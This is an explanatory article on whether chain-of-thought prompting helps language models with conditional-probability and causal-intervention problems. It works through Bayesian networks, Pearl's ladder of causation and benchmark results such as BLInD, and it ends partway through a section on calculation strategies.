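# Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning: Whether It Helps Language Models, and How the Gains Depend on Model Size

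## What are chain-of-thought prompting, conditional probability and intervention?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the prompt is the text a user gives it to continue. The model's output depends on numerical parameters, which its developer sets by training it on very large amounts of text. The number of parameters is the model's scale. Researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, mainly for arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic puzzles. They soon tried it on problems of probability and of cause and effect, such as how likely a disease is after a positive test, or whether a treatment would help. These problems have exact answers if the prompt includes the necessary numbers and assumptions, and reaching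 those answers takes several calculations that depend on one another.

### Asking for an answer and asking for steps

Direct prompting asks for the answer alone. It can be zero-shot, where the prompt contains only an instruction and a question, or few-shot, where a few solved examples come before the question. The model learns the task and the expected format from the examples, without any change to its parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting can also be zero-shot or few-shot.

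The few-shot form of chain-of-thought prompting came first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) started with ordinary few-shot prompts, in which each example pairs a question with a bare answer, and added a worked solution before each answer. They wrote eight such examples by hand for most of their arithmetic tests. One is about how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The direct version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first works out that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

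The real question follows the example. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, so how many does it have? The model answered 27 when prompted with the direct example. With the worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then correctly answered 9. Steps count as a chain of thought here only if they come before the answer, because the model can then use them as it writes the answer. Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models of about 100 billion parameters.

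A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and instead added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. They then gave the model the question and the steps it had written, followed by a second cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number that followed as the answer. They used "Let's think step by step" for every task, whereas someone has to write few-shot examples for each kind of problem.

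The usual measure of success is the gain, which is accuracy with written steps minus accuracy with direct prompting, in percentage points. Kojima and colleagues tested all four combinations on text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, using two sets of school arithmetic problems, MultiArith and the harder GSM8K.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Direct (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
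| MultiArith | none | 17.7 | 78.7 | 61.0 |
| MultiArith | eight | 33.8 | 93.0 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K | none | 10.4 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| GSM8K | eight | 15.6 | 48.7 | 33.1 |

These figures are out of date, since GPT-4 reached 92% on GSM8K in 2023, but they show that examples and written steps have separate effects. Eight examples with only answers raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 5 points, and a single sentence asking for steps raised it by 30. Writing out steps first can also lower accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it reduced the same model's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

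### Prompted steps and built-in reasoning

In all these experiments, the prompt led the model to write out reasoning steps. A reasoning model produces them without such a prompt because its developer trained it to reason at length before answering. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and the procedure makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented case. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers first trained a version called R1-Zero, rewarding it only for correct results, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning between special markers. It was given no human-written reasoning to copy. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the full R1 the developers started with selected examples of long reasoning,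 then alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning.

Users often cannot read this reasoning in full. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, documentation for the GPT-5.5 generation, the models produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. OpenAI bills for these tokens but hides them, offering a summary instead. Developers choose an effort level, which affects how much the model reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to the earlier o-series, says that telling such models to think step by step is unnecessary and can sometimes hurt performance.

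Measuring the gain from chain-of-thought prompting requires a baseline of direct answers, given without written steps, and some current reasoning models no longer offer one. Thinking is always on in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though users can turn it off in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* reports that an instruction to answer directly did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above.

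Models without built-in reasoning, or with it switched off, often write out steps anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to show no working. The models still gave long answers a third of the time, and many of those answers contained real calculation. The paper therefore distinguishes requesting a direct answer from forcing one. To force an answer, the evaluator writes the start of it into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

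The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting on competition mathematics when measured against requested answers, and 16.0 points against forced ones. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons reviewed in the same paper, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in the baseline. A small reported gain can therefore mean either that writing out steps helps little or that the model was already doing it. However, forcing an answer by starting the model's reply and cutting it short can change how the model answers in ways other than preventing reasoning.

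### Conditional probability and Bayesian networks

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases in which B holds. By definition it equals P(A and B) divided by P(B).

*Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) includes an example that shows the two directions such questions can take. It comes from BLInD, the paper's test of probabilistic reasoning in plain text, which uses abstract events named after colours. The green event has probability 0.40. The pink event has probability 0.22 if the green event happens and 0.87 if it does not. How likely is the pink event?

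This is the forward query, from cause to effect. Pink can come about in two ways, with green or without it, and the answer is the sum of the two:

P(pink) = 0.40 × 0.22 + 0.60 × 0.87 = 0.088 + 0.522 = 0.61

The backward query starts from the effect. Someone has observed pink and wants to know how likely green is. Of the total probability of 0.61, the part that includes green is 0.088, so

P(green | pink) = 0.088 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14

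This second calculation applies Bayes' theorem. Inferring the probability of a cause from an observed effect is called evidential reasoning. Among 1,000 cases, 400 have green, and 88 of those have pink. The other 600 lack green, and 522 of those have pink. So 88 of the 610 cases with pink have green. Observing pink therefore lowers the probability of green from 0.40 to 0.14, because pink is much more common without green. The stated 0.22 is the probability of pink given green, which is easy to mistake for the probability of green given pink.

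Green and pink together form a very small Bayesian network. Such a network is a graph in which each variable is a point and arrows run from some variables, the parents, to others that depend on them directly. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Taken together, the tables fix the joint distribution, that is, the probability of every possible combination of values. Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, give the general rule, which is to multiply each variable's probability given its parents:

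P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

The graph saves a great deal of writing. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations of values, so without a graph a full description takes 1,023 separate numbers. If one variable has no parent and each of the others has exactly one, as in BLInD, 19 numbers are enough. (BLInD's texts state 38, because they give the probability of each event being false as well as true.)

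Even a three-variable network calls for a fairly long written solution. In one example from Nafar and colleagues' few-shot prompts, pink is a parent of both black and red, and the question is how likely black is to be false given that red is true. The text doesn't link black to red directly, so the solution has to go through pink. It sums the probability of "black false and red true" over both values of pink to get 0.1887, does the same for "red true" to get 0.4722, and divides the first by the second to get about 0.40. In their direct prompt, the researchers asked for a number from 00 to 99 with no explanation, so the model had to do any such working without writing it down. In their chain-of-thought prompt, they asked for a detailed explanation that ended with the percentage.

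A different pattern appears when two causes share an effect. Suppose a car fails to start if and only if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and these faults are independent, each with probability 0.1. The car fails to start with probability 0.19. Given that it has failed, the probability of a flat battery is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If the driver then finds the tank empty, that probability drops back to 0.1, because the empty tank already explains the failure. This pattern, called explaining away, cannot arise in BLInD, where no variable has more than one parent.

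A symbolic solver, a program that computes exact answers from a problem stated in a formal language, can do all of this without a language model. Nafar and colleagues used one to produce the correct answers for BLInD. To use a solver on a problem written in ordinary text, someone must first translate the text into a network and a query.

### Seeing and doing

A question about probabilities can concern what is likely in the world as it runs, or what would happen if someone stepped in and changed it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks such questions in what has become known as the ladder of causation. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, lays out three rungs:

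- **Association** concerns seeing. What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease? The expression is an ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x).
- **Intervention** concerns doing. If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? The expression is P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means setting X to x from outside.
- **Counterfactuals** concern imagining that a particular case had gone otherwise. My headache is gone, but was it the aspirin that stopped it?

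Information from a higher rung is enough to answer questions on lower rungs, but the reverse is generally not true. A shop can learn from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. It cannot learn from those records alone what would happen if it doubled the price of toothpaste, because earlier price rises may have happened under different conditions. Pearl argues that more records of the same kind would not help, because the shop also needs to know what causes what.

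The standard example comes from medicine. Let Z be severe illness, X treatment and Y recovery. Half of all patients are severely ill, and the rest are mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones. Among severely ill patients, 50% recover with treatment and 40% without it. Among mildly ill patients, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without it. The expected counts for 1,000 patients are as follows.

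| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 | 500 | 360 |

Treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both severe and mild patients. Yet the treatment looks harmful in the bottom row, where 58% of treated patients recover, against 72% of untreated ones. This happens because 80% of treated patients were severely ill to begin with, against 20% of untreated ones. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Here it is strong enough to reverse the apparent sign of the treatment's effect.

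To find out what treatment does, one has to ask what would happen if everybody received it, the severe and the mild alike. This is the meaning of do(X). In the graph, arrows run from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y. An intervention on X, as Kasetty and colleagues describe it, deletes every arrow that points into X, because severity no longer has any say in who gets treated. The rest of the graph stays as it was. Severe patients are still half of the total, and each kind of patient still recovers at the same rate when treated. The probability of recovery is then

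P(Y | do(X)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

and if nobody receives treatment it is

P(Y | do(not X)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

So treatment helps, by 10 points. The general rule for this graph is the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The sign Σ_z means that one adds up the product over all values z of the confounder. Ordinary conditioning looks almost the same:

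P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X = x)

Seeing and doing average the same recovery rates but weight them differently. Seeing uses the proportion of treated patients who are severely ill (0.8), while doing uses the proportion among all patients (0.5). A randomised trial finds the recovery probability for doing by experiment, because a coin toss, not severity, decides who gets treated.

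The formula gives the right answer only if the graph is correct. Suppose that the same table of 1,000 patients came from a place where severity was a result of the treatment, perhaps a side effect, so that the arrow ran from X to Z. Then nothing in the graph would cause both treatment and recovery, so intervening would give the same probabilities as observing, 0.58 with treatment and 0.72 without. The treatment would then lower the chance of recovery. Pearl also points out that when arrows join all three variables, the observed data cannot contradict the graph. Whoever answers the question has to get the direction of the arrows from elsewhere, such as a sentence in the problem or knowledge of medicine.

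A counterfactual question goes further because it is about one patient whose outcome is already known. An example is whether this severely ill man, who was treated and recovered, would have recovered without treatment. Recovery rates do not determine the answer. Of 100 treated patients like him, 50 recover, and 40 would have recovered untreated. His chance of recovering without treatment was 80% if those 40 are all among the 50 who recovered, but zero if they are all among the 50 who did not. Finding the answer requires what *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls "a fully specified causal model", including assumptions about how treatment works in an individual.

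The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to separating the top two rungs because the definition of an intervention, which concerns what would happen if someone acted, already involves counterfactual reasoning. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) discusses this objection and points to a practical difference that remains. The simpler counterfactuals on the second rung can be computed from observational data and the causal graph, while those on the third typically require the full causal laws. The claim about the second rung holds when the data cover all the relevant variables, but it can fail when there is an unmeasured confounder. The practical difference is what matters for judging answers to test questions, because it determines what information a problem has to supply.

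### What a correct written solution contains

Estimating the effect of an intervention from a text breaks down into smaller tasks. Kasetty and colleagues list three: extracting the graph from the prompt, working out a formula from the graph, and applying the formula to the numbers. CausalCoT, a chain-of-thought prompt built on causal inference, follows a similar order. As Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality for Large Language Models*, describe it in their survey, the model first identifies the graph, the query and the relevant data, and only then calculates. For the treatment example, a complete solution runs like this:

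1. Draw the graph from the text. Severity affects both treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery.
2. Decide which rung the question is on and write it in symbols. "Does treatment make recovery more likely?" asks for P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y | do(not X)).
3. Turn that expression into one that contains only known quantities. Here the adjustment formula does it, with Z as the variable to adjust for.
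4. Collect the numbers that the formula needs: the share of severe patients and the four recovery rates. The rates at which doctors treat severe and mild patients, 0.8 and 0.2, play no part.
5. Calculate 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 and answer yes.

For the simpler question about green and pink, the third step is just the definition of conditional probability, and most of the work is picking the right entries from the tables and doing the arithmetic.

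A mistake in the last step usually makes the number somewhat less accurate, but a mistake in the second step can reverse the answer. If the solver writes P(Y | X) − P(Y | not X) instead, the result will be 0.58 − 0.72 = −0.14, and the solver will conclude that the treatment does harm, even if every later line is free of error.

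## Why might writing out the steps help at all?

The problem about green and pink events already contains every number needed to solve it, so writing out the steps adds no data. The model is also the same whether it writes out the steps or answers at once. One explanation for why the steps can still help is based on which things appeared together in the model's training data. Another is based on how much calculation a model can do before it has to produce a token.

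### Connecting things that never appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) starts from the fact that most texts are about a few closely related things. An article on France names its capital, and an article on Paris describes its climate, but articles on France rarely describe the climate of Paris. A model trained on such articles may do badly on a direct question about the climate of France's capital. It should do better after writing "the capital of France is Paris", because its training data connect Paris with its climate.

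The same idea works for probabilities. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_b P(C | B = b) × P(B = b | A)

A learner that has often seen A with B, and B with C, can work out how A relates to C without ever having seen the two together.

To test this, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The researchers generated random Bayesian networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 arrows, and kept ten in which some variables depended strongly on others that were not their neighbours. From each network they drew a million samples, written as lines such as "X42=1". Each sample covered only a central variable and the variables within a few arrows of it, and about a fifth of these were dropped at random. The researchers also chose 25 strongly related but unconnected pairs of variables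 in each network and made sure no sample contained both members of a pair. The main model had ten layers and about 33 million parameters.

They then gave the model the value of one variable in such a pair and compared three ways of estimating the probability of the other:

- **Direct prediction** reads off the probability that the model gives the target variable straight away.
- **Scaffolded generation** has the model fill in the variables that lie between the two, which the researchers name for it in order.
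- **Free generation** lets the model choose which variables to write, until it reaches the target by itself.

The last two average the results of ten runs, since the model picks the intermediate values at random according to its own probabilities.

On the pairs that never appeared together, scaffolded and free generation both came significantly closer to the true probabilities than direct prediction. Free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation, so the model could find useful steps by itself. Writing irrelevant variables first did not help. On strongly related pairs that did appear together, direct prediction was almost perfect.

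The advantage depended on the structure of the training data. It largely disappeared when each sample contained nearly all the variables. It also did not appear reliably when the neighbourhoods came from a different network's graph, because the variables that then appeared together had little influence on each other and the model had no accurate links to chain. With the right local structure, a model using free generation needed about 200 million training tokens to reach an accuracy that a model using direct prediction reached only after about 650 million, even though the direct-prediction model had seen all the pairs together.

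The paper also proves a result for a simpler case, a single chain of variables in which only neighbours appear together. The proof assumes a learner that balances two aims, matching the data and staying close to a uniform guess, which gives every value the same probability. For neighbouring variables, its best estimate is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform guess. For variables further apart, it has no data, so its direct estimate is just the uniform guess. Chaining the estimates for neighbours gives, on average,

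λ × true probability + (1 − λ) × uniform guess

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The error is therefore 1 − λ times the error of the direct estimate, which is always smaller unless the uniform guess happens to be right.

Suppose the true probability is 0.9, the variable has two values, and there are two links, with the estimate for each giving a weight of 0.8 to the truth. Then λ is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chained estimate is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76, while the direct estimate is 0.5. With ten links, λ would fall to 0.11 and most of the chained estimate's advantage would disappear.

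The theorem applies to averages over many runs. In the experiment, estimates from one or two runs were worse than those from direct prediction, because each run uses particular intermediate values. A written solution that sums over both values of a variable, like the ones for BLInD, avoids this source of noise.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found a similar pattern in much larger models. They trained four existing models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models could recall each one and combine them in writing, but without written steps they did no better than chance at naming the city where Russ's spouse was born. Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) had some success without steps when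 both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt.

The pattern has exceptions. When one fact was invented and the other was real, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of questions correctly without writing out the steps, although the two facts had never appeared together in its training data. The researchers could not explain why.

These results limit what locality can explain about probability problems that state all their numbers, because the prompt has already brought the facts together. Consistent with this, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, a test in which models combine facts from passages in the prompt. If writing out the steps helps much more with calculations, something besides locality must contribute.

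### Doing more calculation than one pass allows

To produce a token, a transformer sends its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A calculation in which each operation needs the result of the one before can therefore be too long for the stack. When the model writes out an intermediate result, it becomes part of the input, and the model can use the whole stack for the next operation.

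*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations called gates. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what circuits of fixed depth can, however long the input. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The proof constructs a transformer that computes one gate per step, writes down the result, and then looks up the inputs for the next gate among the results already written.

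Writing out steps extends what a transformer can compute only if the number of steps grows fast enough with the length of the problem. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's (2026) survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, transformers whose number of steps grows only logarithmically cannot solve any problem that fixed-depth circuits can't. If the number can grow polynomially, one idealised type of transformer can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

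Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as applying a series of rearrangements to five objects. Models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while models that wrote out the partial results could learn the task. The partial results also gave the models more to learn from, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers trained other models to predict the same results without being able to read them back. These models did worse than those that could read them. But the chains were designed by hand for training, so the experiment does not show that a prompt would lead a model to discover them.

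The theorems leave several questions about real models open. Their upper limits apply to any transformer that meets the assumptions, however well it is trained, but their positive results show only that suitable parameters exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) points out that this does not imply that training will find them. Some of the claimed differences also depend on the conjecture that fixed-depth circuits cannot solve certain serial problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes this conjecture as widely believed. Finally, the limits concern inputs of growing length. Fixed-depth circuits can multiply and divide, so no theorem rules out a correct direct answer to the question about green and pink.

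Experiments have measured how much reasoning a model can do in one pass. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models trained from scratch had to combine two facts to give a birth year without writing any intermediate steps. Most stayed near chance, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. The strongest commercial models can do more. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that combined two facts and 34% of those that combined three. As models manage more operations in a single pass, short problems should benefit less from written steps.

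### Errors that build up

Every extra step is also another chance to make a mistake. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and never corrects its mistakes, the chance that it gets ten steps all right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long sequences of simple operations, notes that larger models make fewer errors per step but that their errors still compound.

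The calculation is pessimistic if models catch their own mistakes, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help, while the strongest model corrected only 16.7%. If a model corrected individual steps at the higher rate and never made a correct one wrong, the 60% would rise to about 69%. A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. It estimates that between 20% and 48% of failures on three tests of AI agents resembled this pattern.

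Uncertainty can also build up inside a direct answer. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) analyses a simplified learner that sees solved examples in its prompt, counts the outcomes and picks the most frequent. If each step keeps one of two values with probability 0.9 and flips it with probability 0.1, the gap between the two outcomes' probabilities is 0.8 after one step but only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, after ten. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of that gap, so a learner that sees only the start and end points needs roughly 55 times as many as one that learns a single step. When all ten steps follow the same rule, each worked example also shows that rule ten times, but if every step follows a different rule, the learner cannot pool the observations and the advantage of written steps can disappear.

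Whether writing out the steps helps depends on how accurate the model is without them. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly using ten steps, that is a large gain if its direct answers are right 20% of the time, and a loss if they are right 80% of the time.

### Which tasks gain

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct prompting in 1,218 experiments. Chain-of-thought prompting produced an average gain of 14.2 points for symbolic tasks, such as tracking the state of an object or finding the shortest path in a graph, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. For everything else, average accuracy was 56.1% with direct prompting and 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting.

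Their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions showed the same division. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, while common sense and reading comprehension questions showed little or no difference. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

The researchers then separated planning from execution. For mathematics problems, they did this by having the model write a short program as its plan. Answering directly from the plan gave only part of the gain, and models did much better when they worked through the plan in writing. Running the program on a computer was better still in most cases. This fits the serial account, since the steps helped mainly by letting the model keep track of intermediate values.

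These averages may understate the effect of written reasoning, because many models reason even in the baseline. Ariel and colleagues looked at competition mathematics questions where models gave long answers despite being asked for only the answer. Those answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when models were forced to answer the same questions directly and 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. Sprague and colleagues checked that direct answers came early in the output in their own tests, but they could not do so for all the papers they collected.

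Later work mostly agrees that gains are small outside mathematics and logic. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two tests about what other people believe or intend, and long reasoning hurt performance on more complex questions of this kind. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that written steps could make models less accurate at perceiving something in an image.

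Writing out the steps does not always help with symbolic tasks, though. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations on the letters of a text, which a simple program can carry out exactly. Turning on built-in reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B. The models already scored close to the maximum on many of these tasks without reasoning, so there was little room for improvement.

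### What to expect for probability and causal questions

Probability problems with several steps resemble the tasks that gain most from written steps, because the solver must keep track of many intermediate values. The gain should be small for a forward query that needs two products and a sum, at least if the model can compute it in one pass. It should be larger for a backward query in a bigger network, which needs two longer sums and a division. Beyond some length, mistakes in the steps should begin to reduce the gain.

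In causal questions, the solver must also choose a graph, a query and a formula before doing any arithmetic. If written steps mainly improve execution, they should help less with these choices than with the arithmetic. The steps also differ from one another, which is less favourable for learning from worked examples, according to the theory of Wang and colleagues.

Locality suggests that writing out the steps may help when a question relies on a model's general knowledge, since a cause and its distant effect may rarely appear in the same text. But the experiment by Prystawski and colleagues tested only association, and the same method can give the wrong answer about an intervention. In the earlier example, a model that starts from "treated", infers how ill such a patient is likely to be and then estimates recovery will arrive at the observed 0.58, not the 0.70 that would result from treating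 everyone. Averaging over more such chains would bring the estimate closer to 0.58.

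## Does writing out steps improve answers about conditional probabilities?

Writing out the steps helped models from 2023 and 2024 a good deal on problems with two or three connected variables, but much less, or not at all, on problems with six or more. The same models did far better when they translated the problem into a program and a computer did the calculation. Most of the evidence comes from BLInD, the test that includes the example of the green and pink events.

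### Small and large networks

Nafar and colleagues generated networks of two to ten yes-or-no variables, filled their tables with random probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, and turned each entry into a sentence using a fixed template. They kept only questions whose answers depend on every variable, so a larger network always means a longer calculation. The test has 100 questions for each network size, 900 in all. An answer counts as right if it is within 0.01 of the exact value. A margin of 0.05 gave almost the same scores, because wrong answers were usually far off.

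The main tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both in versions from June 2023, and Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. These are their zero-shot scores, as percentages of correct answers:

| Variables | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, steps | Llama 3 70B, direct | Llama 3 70B, steps | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 53 | 31 | 63 | 44 | 79 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 21 | 45 | 23 | 63 |
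| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 21 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 7 | 9 | 8 | 21 | 14 | 24 |

Writing out steps raised GPT-4's accuracy by 35 percentage points on questions with two variables and 40 with three, but by only one point with five. On the 500 questions about larger networks, its accuracy stayed at 8%, though a sample of that size would usually reveal a true gain of more than about four points. Llama 3's largest gain was smaller than GPT-4's, but it still gained 6 points on the larger networks. GPT-3.5 gained 20 points with two variables and almost nothing with more. Guessing a random whole number from 0 to 99 would be right about 3% of the time, and the direct answers of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 on large networks were no more accurate than that.

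The scores for two variables include some questions that need no calculation. If A is the parent of B, the test can ask for P(B), P(A and B), P(A | B) or P(B | A), but the text already states P(B | A). If a quarter of the questions were of this last type and GPT-4 got them all right with either prompt, its gain on the remaining questions would be about 47 points, compared with 35 overall.

As the number of variables increased, GPT-4's accuracy fell faster than it would have with a constant error rate per variable. If each variable after the first had multiplied the chance of success by 0.79, accuracy would have been 62% with three variables, 49% with four and 39% with five. The actual figures were 63%, 27% and 10%. Either the later steps were harder, or the number of steps grew faster than the number of variables.

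Of two weaker models, Mistral 7B improved only from 4% to 5% on average when it wrote out its reasoning, and Llama 2 70B fell from 6% to 2%. On two-variable networks, Llama 2 dropped from 25% to 8%. Llama 3 70B has as many parameters but gained 32 points on the same questions, so something other than model size must explain the difference.

Nafar and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts with three solved examples. Examples with worked solutions helped slightly more than simply asking for steps, raising GPT-4 from 24% to 29%, GPT-3.5 from 9% to 12% and Llama 3 from 21% to 22%. With examples that gave only answers, all three models fell to 1%. The researchers conclude that such examples confuse the models. But the three models had exactly the same score at every network size, which would be surprising if each had tried the problems and made its own mistakes. A shared fault in how the answers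 were formatted or read seems at least as likely. GPT-4's 28-point gain from answer-only examples to worked solutions is therefore a poor measure of what the steps contributed. Ariel and colleagues guard against this problem by scoring every answer twice, once strictly by format and once by content alone.

The gains were larger on a second test, which Nafar and colleagues adapted from CLadder. They describe CLadder as a set of causal questions, mostly with yes-or-no answers, about situations with at most four variables. They kept the descriptions, which read more naturally than BLInD's coloured events, and wrote 100 new questions that ask for a probability. With zero-shot prompts, written steps raised GPT-4's score from 20% to 65%, Llama 3's from 0% to 47% and GPT-3.5's from 0% to 9%. The zeros are slightly worse than guessing, so format may have affected these scores too. Still, GPT-4's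 45-point gain is consistent with its results on BLInD's smallest networks, and the more natural wording did not make the task harder.

### Reading the problem and solving it

A model could fail on a ten-variable network because it misreads the 38 probabilities in the text, or because it cannot work out the answer from them. To test reading separately, Nafar and colleagues asked the models to list all the probabilities and, in another prompt, all the arrows in the network. They counted a list as right only if it was complete and free of errors.

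GPT-4 listed the numbers and arrows without mistakes for problems of every size, but even with written steps it solved only 8% of the larger ones. Llama 3 listed the numbers almost perfectly and the arrows with 89% accuracy for ten variables. GPT-3.5 was at least 94% accurate on the numbers, but its accuracy on the arrows fell to 73% for nine variables.

The researchers then had the models write three kinds of programs instead of solutions in words. Each kind leaves a different amount of work to the model. The green and pink events illustrate all three. Green has probability 0.40, and pink has probability 0.22 if green occurs and 0.87 if it doesn't. The question is how likely green is, given pink.

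**PAL**, short for program-aided language models, has the model write the solution as ordinary Python arithmetic. It has to find the formula itself, and Python does the sums:

```
both = 0.40 * 0.22
pink = both + 0.60 * 0.87
answer = both / pink
```

**Monte Carlo** replaces the formula with a simulation. The model writes a function that draws green with probability 0.40, then draws pink with probability 0.22 if green occurred and 0.87 if it did not. In 100,000 runs, pink occurs about 61,000 times, and about 8,800 of those runs also include green, so the estimated probability of green given pink is 0.14. The function has to draw parents before their children, but the model can write it without using Bayes' theorem.

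**ProbLog** is a programming language for probabilistic logic, and its engine is a symbolic solver. The model only restates the problem:

```
0.40::green.
0.22::pink :- green.
0.87::pink :- not green.
evidence(pink, true).
query(green).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". The first three lines describe the network, the fourth gives the observation and the last gives the question. The engine finds the formula and carries out the calculation.

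All three methods used the same three examples as the few-shot prompts for written steps, with the solutions rewritten as programs. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | GPT-3.5, all sizes | Llama 3 70B, all sizes | GPT-4, all sizes | GPT-4, 6 to 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 12 | 22 | 29 | 12 |
| PAL | 19 | 40 | 48 | 24 |
| Monte Carlo | 46 | 87 | 94 | 91 |
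| ProbLog | 62 | 89 | 98 | 97 |

With PAL, the model writes a program instead of a written solution, so it no longer does the arithmetic itself. This raised GPT-4's accuracy from 78% to 100% on two-variable networks, but accuracy on ten-variable networks stayed at 7%. Arithmetic errors therefore explain the failures on the small networks, while on the large ones GPT-4 usually failed to write down a correct calculation. The large improvement came only with Monte Carlo and ProbLog, which don't require the model to plan the calculation.

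Planning is difficult partly because the model has to choose a manageable order for the calculations. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied later models on similar networks in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* and distinguished two strategies. Suppose ten binary variables form a chain and the question is how likely the last one is. A brute-force solution goes through every combination of the other nine, which requires calculating 512 products of ten numbers each. An incremental solution calculates the probability of the second variable from the first, the third from the second, and so on, which takes nine steps of two multiplications each. A model that starts with brute force is very unlikely to finish without a mistake, even if it is good at arithmetic.

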